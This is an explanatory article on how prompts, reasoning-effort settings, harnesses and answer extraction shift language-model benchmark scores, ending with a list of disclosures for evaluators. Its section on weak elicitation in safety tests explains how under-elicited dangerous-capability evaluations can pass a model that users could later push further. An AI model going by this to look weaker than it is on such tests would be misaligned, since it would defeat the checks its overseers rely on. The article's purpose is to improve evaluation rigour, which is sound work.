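Across all 20 models, the median effect of the suffix on GSM8K was 0.45 points, and 15 models stayed within 2 points of their default score. The four models that gained the most were among the five weakest by default. On AQuA-RAT, the median effect was about 2 points, or five of the 254 questions.

Khan and colleagues don't report how often the models wrote out steps under the default prompt, but the scores strongly suggest that most did on GSM8K. GPT-4o mini, for example, scored 88.48% by default, but only 32.8% when Sprague and colleagues made it answer directly. The two studies used different prompts, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 56 points.

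The other five benchmarks test commonsense, reading and general knowledge. On TriviaQA, 18 of the 20 models gained, and the median change across all 20 was a gain of 1.6 points. On OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test, the effects ranged from a loss of 53 points for Gemma 3 12B to a gain of 28 for Llama 3.2 3B. Swings that large in both directions are hard to explain by reasoning alone.

### A model that scored no better than guessing

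Gemma 3 12B scored 20.87% on AQuA-RAT by default and 23.23% with the suffix, close to the roughly 20% expected from guessing among five options. These low scores are strange because the same model solved 86% of GSM8K problems without being given a role. When Khan and colleagues gave it an expert role, its AQuA-RAT score rose to 67.32%, the largest improvement they found. The role prompt also asked for step-by-step thinking, so that request can't explain why it raised the score more than the suffix did.

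The way answers were extracted might explain why Gemma's AQuA-RAT scores differ between the plain and role prompts. Khan and colleagues write that their program takes the earliest acceptable answer in the output, which on AQuA-RAT is a capital letter from A to E. They also mention looking for a phrase such as "The answer is" and scanning backwards, so the exact procedure is unclear. In the examples they print, Gemma's conclusion starts with "Final Answer:" under the two plain prompts and with "The correct answer is" under the role prompts. A program that searched for the first capital letter from A to E, even inside a word, would take the A of "Answer" under the plain prompts and the chosen option under the role prompts.

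If the program returned A for nearly every question, the score would be close to the share of questions whose answer is A, which should be around 20%. Both plain prompts scored about that. But the role prompts could score well only if the model stated its answer near the start of the response, before other capital letters. The printed examples leave out the reasoning, so they don't show whether the model did this.

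This explanation is an inference, but other scores in the study make it more likely. On a reading test with four options, where guessing would score about 25%, Gemma 3 12B also scored 23.70% by default and 84.02% with a role. Gemma 2 9B scored 3.94% on AQuA-RAT in the role of a poet, far below guessing. Either the model stopped choosing options or the program couldn't find its choices, and in both cases the score wouldn't measure its algebra.

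The printed example is some evidence that the role prompt may have improved Gemma's answers. It asks which relation between two expressions is impossible, and the correct option is D. Gemma chose B by default, A with the suffix and D with a role. But this is a single question that the researchers picked as an illustration, so it can't account for a gap of 44 points. Misread answers are more likely to be the main cause, and someone with the saved outputs could check this quickly.

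Similar caution applies to GPT-4.1's 12.59-point loss. With the suffix, it scored 17 points lower than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. With the better of two role prompts, which also included an instruction to think step by step, it scored 82.68%. Khan and colleagues report only the best role and wording for each model, which inflates that score a little. Even so, asking GPT-4.1 to reason clearly doesn't have to lower its score by 12 points on these questions.

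### Models trained to reason

The models in Khan and colleagues' study write steps because their training data included such responses. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. This training favours certain openings and also leads models to write long chains of thought in which they check and correct themselves. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early reasoning models. Developers can then train smaller models on a large reasoning model's solutions, a process called distillation.

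Users often can't read this reasoning in full. When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, it hid the chain of thought. According to Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the company's two reasons were to let the model reason about its safety rules without showing users the intermediate steps and to protect a competitive advantage. Anthropic's current models return either a summary of the thinking or none of it, but Anthropic charges for all the tokens. A model that shows only a short answer may therefore have reasoned first. In one example from Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, 312 of 348 output tokens are thinking.

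Developers now offer settings that control this thinking. Some models have a switch that turns it on or off, and many have a reasoning effort setting with several levels. The defaults differ even between models from one company:

| Model | Default | How to get an answer without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Effort "none" | Keep the default |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Effort "medium" | Set effort to "none" |
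| GPT-6.1 Sol | Effort "medium" | Not available; the lowest level is "low" |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Effort "medium" | No off switch, but the model may skip thinking on easy requests |
| Gemma 4 | Thinking off | Leave out the marker that turns it on |

On Claude models, the level guides how much the model thinks but doesn't set a fixed amount. The model determines whether and how long to think for each request, and even the highest level doesn't guarantee thinking. The generation limit covers both the thinking and the answer.

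### Testing the phrase on reasoning models

If a model already reasons at length, the suffix should do very little. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, tested this on seven open reasoning models and concluded that the phrase still helps in most cases. Five of the models were distilled versions of DeepSeek's R1, built on Qwen or Llama models. Their scores with the default prompt and with the suffix were:

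| Model | GSM8K | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B (Qwen) | 5.7 → 32.8 | 14.4 → 37.7 | 3.3 → 3.3 |
| R1-7B (Qwen) | 35.7 → 69.6 | 29.4 → 65.8 | 6.7 → 6.7 |
| R1-8B (Llama) | 78.2 → 79.4 | 64.3 → 68.4 | 36.7 → 3.3 |
| R1-14B (Qwen) | 82.9 → 82.2 | 35.3 → 61.5 | 6.7 → 13.3 |
| R1-32B (Qwen) | 82.7 → 92.0 | 42.3 → 75.6 | 10.0 → 13.3 |

Some of these gains are as large as those of 2022, but the default scores look wrong. R1-32B solved 42.3% of the MATH problems by default, while the much smaller R1-8B solved 64.3%. The template for the Qwen models, including R1-32B, labelled the text "Question:" and "Answer:", while the one for R1-8B, the Llama model, used "User:" and "Assistant:", which is closer to a chat. The base models also differ, so the template may not fully explain the gap.

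Ge and colleagues found that many responses to the default prompt on MATH contained fewer than 30 tokens of thinking. The models often didn't reason, probably because the plain template didn't resemble the conversations in which they had learned to do it. In that situation the suffix makes a worked solution the likely continuation, as it does for a base model. R1-8B did much better with the default prompt, and the suffix added only 1.2 points on GSM8K and 4.1 on MATH.

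Other responses contained too many reflections, such as "Wait" followed by another check. On AIME 2024, R1-32B wrote an average of 414 reflections per problem by default and about 8 with the suffix. Ge and colleagues think training made the models overuse such words, but the models may have been stuck in loops. The researchers used greedy decoding with a limit of 32,768 tokens, and a response that filled that limit with 414 reflections would have one about every 80 tokens. The suffix may have prevented the loops, but it didn't help the models solve many more problems. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and R1-32B's score rose from three correct answers to four, while R1-8B's fell from 11 to one.

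A single worked example raised R1-32B's AIME score from 10% to 56.7%, which also suggests that the default prompt was eliciting less than the model could do. The study therefore shows that the phrase can recover performance a reasoning model loses to an unsuitable prompt format. It provides little evidence about a model running in its intended format with thinking switched on. For such a model, one would expect something closer to the marginal gains in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*.

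### Turning thinking off

A comparison with thinking on and off seems like the modern version of the 2022 experiment, but "off" isn't the same as direct answering. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B still wrote about 150 tokens for each GSM8K problem in Nie and colleagues' tests, and scored 93.1%. That left little for its thinking mode to add. The total benefit of reasoning has two parts:

Score(thinking) − Score(direct) = [Score(thinking) − Score(off)] + [Score(off) − Score(direct)]

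A model can also benefit from the steps it writes in its ordinary response. In Greenblatt's results, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.2% when it answered directly and 90.6% with thinking, but that gain combines the benefit of thinking with the benefit of writing out steps. It doesn't show how much the score would drop if the model wrote as usual with thinking switched off.

Comparing different models also makes the effect of thinking harder to isolate. In Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 solves 89.2% of the AIME 2026 problems with thinking on, while Gemma 3 27B, which has no thinking mode, solves 20.8%. Thinking probably accounts for a good part of that gap, but the models also differ in training and design. Separating the effect of thinking from those differences would require running Gemma 4 with thinking off.

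The same report lists DeepSeek V4 Pro both with and without thinking. On Arena, where people compare two responses without knowing which models wrote them, its rating was 1458 with thinking and 1456 without, each with a margin of error of about 5. A 2-point difference means people would prefer the thinking version about 50.3% of the time. Arena measures people's preferences on whatever they happen to ask, so this result doesn't contradict the large gains on competition mathematics. But it suggests that for many everyday requests, people hardly notice whether the model thought first.

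### What developers advise

OpenAI's advice on the suffix depends on whether the model reasons without being asked. Its *Reasoning best practices*, which covers models such as o3 and o4-mini, tells developers to avoid chain-of-thought prompts. It calls "think step by step" unnecessary and warns that it can sometimes hurt performance, but gives no scores.

OpenAI gives the opposite advice for GPT-5.4, whose default effort is "none". *Using GPT-5.4* recommends encouraging the model to think or to outline its steps when effort is at that level. Its example prompt asks how much gold it would take to coat the Statue of Liberty in a 1 mm layer. The prompt begins "Think carefully and outline your steps before answering", which is the 2022 technique in slightly different words. Anthropic gave similar advice in 2025, recommending traditional chain-of-thought prompting to developers who had turned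 thinking off.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* doesn't include the phrase in its prompting advice. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have the "none" setting, so a developer can't put them in the mode where the older advice applied. That advice could still be useful for GPT-6.1 Terra and the other GPT-6 models that have the setting.

Anthropic recommends choosing an effort level first and adding instructions only if the model still thinks too much or too little. It suggests adding "Please think hard before responding." to a message to encourage Claude to think about it, or "Answer directly without deliberating." to discourage thinking, but warns that the exact wording can matter. The second phrase doesn't work reliably on Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2, and in Anthropic's tests it didn't stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above.

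A model told to answer immediately may still think first, so its score may not be a true direct-answering baseline. Anthropic reports the number of thinking tokens with each response, which shows whether the model did any thinking.

Google DeepMind instructs developers to turn on Gemma 4's reasoning with a special marker instead of a phrase like "Let's think step by step." The marker goes at the start of the system message, the part of the prompt that holds general instructions, and the model then writes a reasoning trace before its answer.

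### Has the effort setting replaced the suffix?

In models that have an effort setting, the setting now does most of what the suffix did in 2022. Both can make a model write more before it answers. Like the suffix, the setting can work by adding to the prompt. Gemma's marker is a piece of text in the prompt. Anthropic also inserts the chosen effort level into the prompt, which is why changing it can stop the system from reusing earlier processing. The model must have learned from training what these insertions mean, much as Olmo learned to start reasoning after "Chicken".

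"Let's think step by step" was originally placed at the start of the model's own answer, but some models no longer allow this. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude models from version 4.6 onwards reject requests that end with a partly written answer. On these models, the phrase can only appear as a request in a message or in the system prompt.

Effort settings are only partly comparable to the 2022 suffix. The suffix often determined whether a model reasoned at all, whereas a change from "medium" to "high" effort mostly changes how much it reasons. The closest match to the 2022 experiment is therefore a change from "none" to any other level. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, higher effort in this programming tool also makes Claude read more files, check more of its work and continue for longer before asking the user.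 A higher score on a programming benchmark could come from any of these changes. The comparison is closer for mathematics questions answered without tools, where extra effort has fewer ways to help.

More reasoning effort isn't always better. OpenAI advises developers to improve their prompts before raising the effort on GPT-5.4, and describes effort as a final adjustment rather than the main way to improve quality. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI suggests "xhigh" effort only for the hardest long-running tasks and for evaluations that test the model's limits.

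Most of this evidence comes from developers' instructions, which show how they intend the settings to work but not how many points each one is worth. A direct test would run one model on the same questions with four prompts: effort at "none" and at "high", each with and without the suffix. If effort has taken over the suffix's role, the suffix should help at "none" and do almost nothing at "high":

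Overlap = [Score(none, suffix) − Score(none)] − [Score(high, suffix) − Score(high)]

The questions would have to be ones where the model doesn't already write out its steps at "none". A recent model would probably write them out on GSM8K anyway, so both brackets would be close to zero.

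## Comparing models fairly when scores depend on prompting

A prompt that helps one model more than another can change which one scores higher. In December 2023, Google announced that its model Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU, compared with 87.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), also gives scores with five solved examples and no sampled reasoning, the usual way of running MMLU at the time. In that setup, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%.

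For the 90.0% score, Google used a method it called uncertainty-routed chain of thought:

1. The model writes 32 chains of thought for a question, each ending in an answer.
2. A program finds the most common answer and the share of the 32 chains that reached it.
3. If that share is above a threshold, the most common answer counts.
4. If not, the program ignores all 32 chains and uses the answer that the model gives without reasoning.

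Suppose the threshold is 60%. If 24 of the 32 chains (75%) end in C, the answer is C. If only 14 (44%) do, the model's direct answer counts instead. Google chose a separate threshold for each model, using questions outside the test set.

An appendix breaks the method into its parts:

| Protocol | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4 by 2.7 |
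| Greedy decoding without reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4 by 0.2 |
| Most common answer of 32 chains | 85.0% | About 87.3% | GPT-4 by about 2.3 |
| 32 chains with routing | 90.0% | 87.3% | Gemini Ultra by 2.7 |

Gemini Ultra leads under only one of the four prompting setups. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, which makes the standard error of the gap between two such scores only about 0.4 points, so chance can't explain the change in which model leads.

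Routing added 5 points to Gemini Ultra's score but nothing to GPT-4's. When Gemini Ultra's chains led to different answers, its direct answer must often have been right where the most common answer was wrong. GPT-4's direct answers apparently had no such advantage. With a low enough threshold, the method always accepts the most common answer, so tuning the threshold would leave GPT-4's score about the same.

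Google's comparison may have favored Gemini even though both models used the same procedure, because Gemini's developers designed it and could study their own model's errors much more closely than GPT-4's. Gemini Ultra did score 90.0% with 32 chains and routing. Google used that score to claim that Gemini Ultra was the first model to beat human experts on MMLU, whose creators put the experts' score at 89.8%. With five solved examples, the model scored 6 points below the experts.

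Other rows in the same table also compare models prompted in different ways. The smaller Gemini Pro scores 79.1% with eight chains, while GPT-3.5 scores 70% with five solved examples. When both models get five examples, Gemini Pro's lead shrinks from 9 points to 1.8. An outside test from the same month, *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023), found Gemini Pro behind GPT-3.5 Turbo on most MMLU subjects. Gemini Pro chose option D far too often, which suggests that the multiple-choice format lowered its scores.

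The step-by-step suffix can reverse a ranking without sampling or routing. In Khan and colleagues' results on AQuA-RAT, GPT-4.1 led GPT-4o by 8 points with the default prompt but trailed it by 4 with the suffix, though misread answers may account for part of the change.

### The same prompt for every model

The simplest rule is to give every model the same prompt. The argument for it goes like this:

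1. A gap between two models' scores can come from the models or from how the evaluator treated them.
2. If the evaluator treats both models identically, the treatment can't have caused the gap.
3. So the gap comes from the models.

The second premise is the weak one, because giving two models the same text doesn't treat them the same if training has prepared only one of them for it. The "Question:" and "Answer:" labels that seemed to stop some distilled R1 models from reasoning would be harmless for many base models. The conclusion is still true in the sense that the models respond differently to the prompt, but they may not differ in mathematical ability, which is what most readers of a mathematics score want to know.

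To see how a common prompt can mislead, let best(M) be the highest score that any tested protocol gets from model M, and let the shortfall be the amount by which M falls below that score under the common prompt. Then:

Score(A) − Score(B) = [best(A) − best(B)] − [shortfall(A) − shortfall(B)]

Gemini Ultra's best score is 2.7 points higher than GPT-4's. When both models were prompted with five solved examples, Gemini Ultra scored 6.3 points below its best and GPT-4 only 0.9 points below its own. Gemini Ultra's shortfall was 5.4 points larger, which put it 2.7 points behind GPT-4. A common prompt gives the same ranking as the best prompts only if any extra shortfall of the model with the higher best score is smaller than its lead.

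Comparing models on the same prompt is fairer if the evaluator makes sure that the grading program extracts every model's answers correctly, since extraction errors can cause part of a model's lower score. Testing several shared prompts also helps, because a single prompt may happen to suit one model.

Testing every model with the same prompt is right for a developer who wants to switch models without rewriting a prompt that already works. That developer needs to know if a new model has trouble with the prompt.

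### The best prompt for each model

An evaluator can instead look for the prompt that suits each model best and compare the highest scores. The case for this rule also has three steps:

1. The comparison is meant to show what each model can do.
2. A poor prompt can hide an ability, but a good prompt can't make a model solve problems reliably if it lacks the ability to solve them.
3. So the highest score is the closest estimate of what the model can do.

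The second premise needs clean scoring, since a lenient extraction rule or leaked answers could also produce a high score. It also needs a limit on what the prompt may contain, because a prompt that includes a full method for solving the problem tests whether the model can follow that method. "Let's think step by step" is well within this limit because it contains no method.

Nobody can try every prompt, so the highest score found is only a lower bound on what a model can do. If the best scores found are 90% for model A and 87% for model B, B may still be better with a prompt that nobody has tried. A model also has an advantage if its evaluator is more skilful or better funded, and a company comparing its own model with a rival's has an incentive to work harder on prompts for its own.

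A model tested with more phrases than another can score higher without being better, because the best score from many phrases is partly luck. In the earlier example of 20 equally good phrases, a model tested with all of them would appear about 6 points better on average than an equally good model tested with only one. Giving every model the same number of attempts makes the comparison fairer, and scoring the chosen prompts on new questions removes the luck. Differences in prompting skill remain, because the evaluator still decides which prompts to try.

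This rule suits a company that will spend weeks adapting its prompts to whichever model it buys. It would mislead someone who types a question into a chat window and takes the first answer.

### Equal computing cost

Neither rule takes account of how much computation a score required. Routing needed 32 chains of thought per question, plus a direct answer for the questions where the chains disagreed. An equal-cost comparison sets a budget C and gives each model the best protocol it can afford:

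Score at budget C = highest score among protocols that cost no more than C

Comparing models at equal cost stops an evaluator from raising a model's score by spending more on extra samples. It also lets a cheap model make several attempts for the price of one by an expensive model, as real users can.

It is hard to compare the resources that models use to answer a question. Token counts don't reflect the extra computation a large model does for each token. Customers care about price, but companies can change it overnight without changing the model. Outsiders usually can't measure how much computation a commercial model does.

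Comparing models at a single budget can also be misleading, because one model may score higher at low cost and another at high cost. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, which ranks models on a series of reasoning tests, plots scores against cost per task, so readers can compare models at their own budget. If one model's curve is above another's everywhere, its lead doesn't depend on the budget.

Research papers often use scores as evidence that a new method works, and the choice of prompting rule can determine whether the method seems to work.

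### When the baseline is too low

Reinforcement learning became a popular way to improve models' mathematics scores in 2025. Papers on new versions of the method typically report a model's score before and after training and present the difference as the improvement. That year, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers of this kind. They compared each paper's score for the model before reinforcement learning with scores for the same model from its developer or standardised evaluations.

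In most of the papers, the reported starting score was far too low. In several, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did under a proper evaluation. Chandak and colleagues suggest causes that can be corrected without training, such as an unsuitable answer format, poor answer extraction, the wrong sampling temperature or a short generation limit.

One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 even when the rewards had nothing to do with correct answers. It put the untrained model at about 49%. A standardised evaluation put the same model at 64.3%, and two other papers on reinforcement learning gave 63.6% and 64.8%. Replacing the baseline makes the gains much smaller:

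| What training rewarded | Reported gain | Gain over a 64.3% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 points | 13.5 points |
| Agreement with the model's most common answer | 26.5 points | 11.2 points |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 points | 9.3 points |
| Nothing in particular (random rewards) | 21.4 points | 6.1 points |
| The right answer format | 16.4 points | 1.1 points |

The last column subtracts 15.3 points from every gain, on the assumption that a better protocol would raise only the untrained model's score. A critic pointed out that a better protocol might also raise the trained model's score. If it raised both equally, the reported gains would be correct. Chandak and colleagues agreed that testing both models under one reliable protocol would be better, but the weights of the papers' trained models hadn't been released.

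The true gains are therefore probably between the two columns. They would be close to the smaller numbers if training mostly taught the model to produce readable answers, because a better protocol would then do little to raise the trained model's score. Scores rose even when training rewarded only the answer's format and ignored whether it was right, which suggests that learning to produce readable answers accounted for a good part of the gains. The Olmo experiments also suggest this, since a two-token opening raised the untrained model's score slightly above that of the version trained by reinforcement learning.

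Using the same prompt before and after training doesn't solve this problem. Training adapts the model to the prompt used in training, so a prompt that works badly for the untrained model will make almost any training look effective. To support their claim that training improved reasoning, these papers need to show that the trained model beats the best result that prompting can get from the untrained one. Chandak and colleagues argue that it should at least beat the untrained model prompted with a few solved examples, which are easy to add.

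*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) explains why low baselines are so common. Researchers usually choose the competing methods, run them themselves and decide which benchmarks to report. This can favour their own method even if they don't cheat. Someone who has spent months on a new technique will notice when its output looks broken and fix the problem, but may run the baseline once and record the score.

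The pattern also appears outside language models. Stoltz and colleagues cite a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 76 papers that claimed to solve certain equations faster with machine learning than with standard numerical methods. In 60 of them, the numerical methods were weaker than they should have been.

### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

Newer benchmarks test models as agents that take many actions in a row. Their protocols include a harness as well as a prompt. The harness is the software that sends the model its observations, carries out its actions and determines how much of its earlier work the model can still use.

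ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games in which the model isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work out both by trying things. The score depends on how many levels the model completes and on how many actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time.

The foundation behind the benchmark tests models with two kinds of harness, which it describes in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes that it chooses to keep. A provider adapter uses features of the developer's own system. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations so that they still fit. These are GPT-6 Astra's scores from September 2026, with the total cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars:

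| Reasoning effort | Score, standard | Score, adapter | Cost, standard | Cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

Raising the effort from medium to max added 24 points with the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter. A researcher testing how much effort helps would therefore have reached very different conclusions depending on the harness.

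The model also cost less to run at higher effort, because it solved the games in fewer actions and needed fewer calls. Runs compared at equal effort can therefore differ greatly in cost. For this model, the equal-cost rule clearly favours the adapter, whose most expensive run in the table cost less than the cheapest run with the standard harness and scored 36 points higher.

The split remained when newer models arrived. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives these results from December:

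| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The 30-point difference for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from the adapter, which gives the model access to reasoning it would otherwise lose after every move. This isn't a prompting effect, because the adapter changes the information available to the model rather than the wording of the question. The weights are the same in both columns, though, so the gap still comes from elicitation in the broad sense.

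ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and Fable 5.2 is ahead on it. But customers don't have to accept the harness's restrictions. A developer who builds an agent with GPT-6.2 Astra can keep the reasoning between requests, so the adapter score may better predict how that agent will perform. However, each adapter relies on one company's features, and the table has no adapter score for Fable 5.2, so it doesn't show which model would score higher with its own adapter.

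A benchmark that is too easy under one protocol can still measure progress under another. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, which leaves no room for improvement. With the standard harness, they scored 62.7% and 70.3%.

Developers have an obvious reason to advertise the higher score. The opening of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives the 99.9% score without naming the harness. OpenAI had argued for its settings in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its researchers wondered why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on simple puzzles when it had solved open problems in mathematics. Keeping the model's reasoning and compressing long conversations tripled its score. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

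An outside team raised the score of the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, much further, from 13.3% to 95.4% on the public games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a harness that makes the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan.

This example applies the best-effort rule in full and also shows its weaknesses. The team ran every game once, reran those with scores below 80 at higher effort, and kept the better result for each, so a second try could only raise the score. Their best result, 99.0%, used two Claude models in the same way, so it isn't a score for either one. Much of the credit for the jump also belongs to the people who thought of having the model write programs. Another team might or might not have found an equally good harness for a different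 model.

### The same prompt in a chat window

Most published scores are measured through an API, which lets software send requests directly to a model. Chatbots, which most people use instead, add the company's hidden instructions and settings, so pasting a benchmark prompt into a chat window doesn't reproduce the benchmark's protocol, even if every word is the same.

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) measured the difference between API and chatbot scores for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks. Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent each question to the API and the chatbot within seconds of each other, opened a fresh chat every time and repeated this five times. They turned off memory and, where they could, web search. They used the same program to extract and grade the answers from both.

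API scores were 3.4 points higher than chatbot scores on average. API answers were also more consistent, with two runs of the same question both right or both wrong 2.1 points more often. For ChatGPT, the score gap was about as large as the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 when both ran through the API. The systems could also rank differently as chatbots than through the API, so a buyer who picked the model with the best API score might not get the best chatbot.

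The researchers then tried to make the API behave like the chatbot by adding publicly circulated copies of the companies' hidden instructions and varying the sampling and reasoning settings. Some changes affected the scores, but none reliably closed the gap.

Some of the 3.4-point gap may come from comparing slightly different models. Companies don't publish exactly which model answers in a chat window, so Wang and colleagues had to match each chatbot to the closest model in the API. For six of the benchmarks, they used 858 questions that other researchers had selected from 28,659 as especially informative about a model's ability. These questions may produce larger gaps between any two systems than the full benchmarks would. Answer extraction is unlikely to explain the gap, since the program found an answer in 99.9% of responses and people agreed with its decisions in 98.7% of the difficult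 cases they checked.

This gap is larger than the effect that the suffix has on most recent models' scores compared with the default prompt. A chatbot's hidden instructions may already include a request for reasoning or for short answers, and either could change how much "Let's think step by step" affects the score. A suffix effect measured through the API may therefore not hold in the chatbot.

### Weak elicitation in safety tests

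A prompt that brings out too little of a model's ability makes the ranking unfair in most comparisons, and it can lead to a dangerous decision in a safety test. Developers and governments test models before release for abilities such as breaking into computer networks, and a low score is a reason to release a model with fewer precautions.

The reasoning behind such a decision has a step that is easy to miss:

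1. The model scored low on a test of a dangerous ability.
2. Nobody who uses the model will get much more out of it than the evaluators did.
3. So the model doesn't give its users that ability.

A success shows that a model can do a task, at least under the conditions of the test, but a failure may only mean that the evaluators used the wrong prompt, set too short a generation limit or used a harness that discarded the model's reasoning. Evaluators have a few weeks and a limited budget to find a better setup, whereas users can keep trying for as long as the model is available.

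In the original suffix experiment, anyone who tested text-davinci-002 on MultiArith only with direct answering would have concluded that it couldn't do multi-step arithmetic. That mistake would have been harmless, but if the test had been for a dangerous skill, the evaluators would have approved the model, and the first person to add "Let's think step by step" would have found the skill they missed.

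GPT-5.6 Sol's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that this can still happen with recent models. In July 2026, the model scored 7.8% on the benchmark's semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones. That same month, Zeng and colleagues got 95.4% on the public games by using a different harness, without changing the weights. Puzzle games aren't dangerous, and the reruns inflated the higher score somewhat. But an evaluator who had set the limit for concern at 50% would have placed the model far below or far above it depending on the harness.

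One response is to add a safety margin. If T is the score at which an ability becomes a concern and g is the most that better elicitation might add, the evaluator should treat the model as below the limit only if:

Measured score + g < T

The margin g is hard to choose because the gain from a new method varies so much between tests. For Gemini Ultra on MMLU, moving from five examples to routing added 6.3 points. For GPT-5.6 Sol on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, a new harness added 82 points. A margin based on knowledge tests would have been far too small for the games, and a margin of 82 points would fail nearly every model on nearly every test. A better way to set g is to test an older model on the same kind of task with the methods available at its release, then measure how much newer methods add.

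Safety evaluators have good reason to prefer the best-effort rule because they want to know what a determined user could achieve. Such a user would also look for the best prompt, use the API if it works better than the chatbot, and build a harness. The rule's bias towards skill and budget is less of a problem here, since evaluators aren't trying to be fair to competing products. Cost still matters, because a result that took a million dollars of computation is weak evidence of what an ordinary criminal could do.

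The same-prompt rule is still useful for tracking change. If evaluators improve their harness between two models, a higher score could come from the new model or the new harness. To tell which, they need to run the old model in the new harness or the new model in the old one. Testing both models in both harnesses takes more runs, but it also shows whether the better harness helps the newer model more.

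## What an evaluator should report

Readers can judge a score only if they know what the evaluator did, whichever rule the evaluator used to choose prompts. One way to check a report is to ask whether a stranger could use it to rerun the evaluation and to tell whether the score is comparable with someone else's.

An evaluator should report the settings, so that others can rerun the test, and also some measurements, so that they can compare scores. For example, if the generation limit was 256 tokens, the evaluator should also report how many outputs reached it, because readers need that number to judge whether the limit lowered the score.

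### The list of disclosures

To make a rerun possible, a report should include:

- the full text the model received, with the system prompt, any solved examples and the suffix in their actual positions
- the exact model version, the company or software that ran it, and the date
- the reasoning effort, the sampling settings and the number of runs
- the generation limit and any stop sequences
- the code that extracted and scored the answers.

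To make the score comparable with others, it should add:

- the baseline score and its prompt, if the report claims that the suffix had an effect
- the share of outputs that reached the generation limit, along with the median and a high percentile of output length, as Verma recommends
- the share of outputs in which the program found no answer, and how it scored them
- a confidence interval, and the result on each question so that others can make paired comparisons
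- how many prompts the evaluator tried, and on which questions.

The last item is easy to leave out because the final score doesn't show which prompts were rejected. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, advises evaluators to record every change to a prompt, the reason for it and its effect on the results. It also suggests dividing the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for first experiments, 70% to 80% for tuning, and the rest for the reported score.

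That split makes the final score imprecise on a small test. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so keeping 25% for the final score leaves about 50, and if a model gets half of them right, its score has a standard error of 7 points. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb. On GSM8K, an evaluator can tune on the separate training problems and keep all 1,319 test questions for the score.

### The software that runs the model

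For a model with open weights, an evaluator should report the name, the version and the inference engine, which is the program that loads the weights and generates the text. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on several engines with the same weights, prompts, greedy decoding and hardware. A 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 78.5% on GSM8K with the reference software and 61.9% with Ollama, a popular engine.

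Two of Ollama's defaults explain much of the gap. Ollama inserted an extra start-of-text token into the prompt, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. Turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.7 points.

A repetition penalty suits written arithmetic poorly, because a result such as 56 has to appear again in the next step. A direct answer has little to repeat, so the same default could lower the score with the suffix while hardly changing the direct-answering baseline, although Pape and colleagues didn't compare prompts. The engine doesn't always matter this much. Qwen3 4B's GSM8K scores differed by at most 0.4 points across all the engines.

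Pape and colleagues recommend reporting the engine and its version, the numerical precision, the hardware and the handling of the chat template. An evaluator who uses a company's API can't see most of these, so they should report the provider, the date and any version identifier the service returns. If the service passes requests on to several providers, the report should name the one that handled each request where possible.

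### A bare claim and a complete record

The claim "Model X scores 85% on GSM8K" leaves out almost everything on the list. The table gives a complete record for the same claim, using invented numbers. For each entry, it also shows which other explanation of the score a reader can check.

| Field | Record | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | No system prompt or solved examples; the question, then "Let's think step by step. End with 'Answer:' and a number." | Worked examples or hidden instructions raised the score |
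| Model | Snapshot of 14 October 2026, through the developer's API on 2 December | The score belongs to another version or provider |
| Reasoning effort | "None", with zero thinking tokens reported | The model's built-in thinking did the work |
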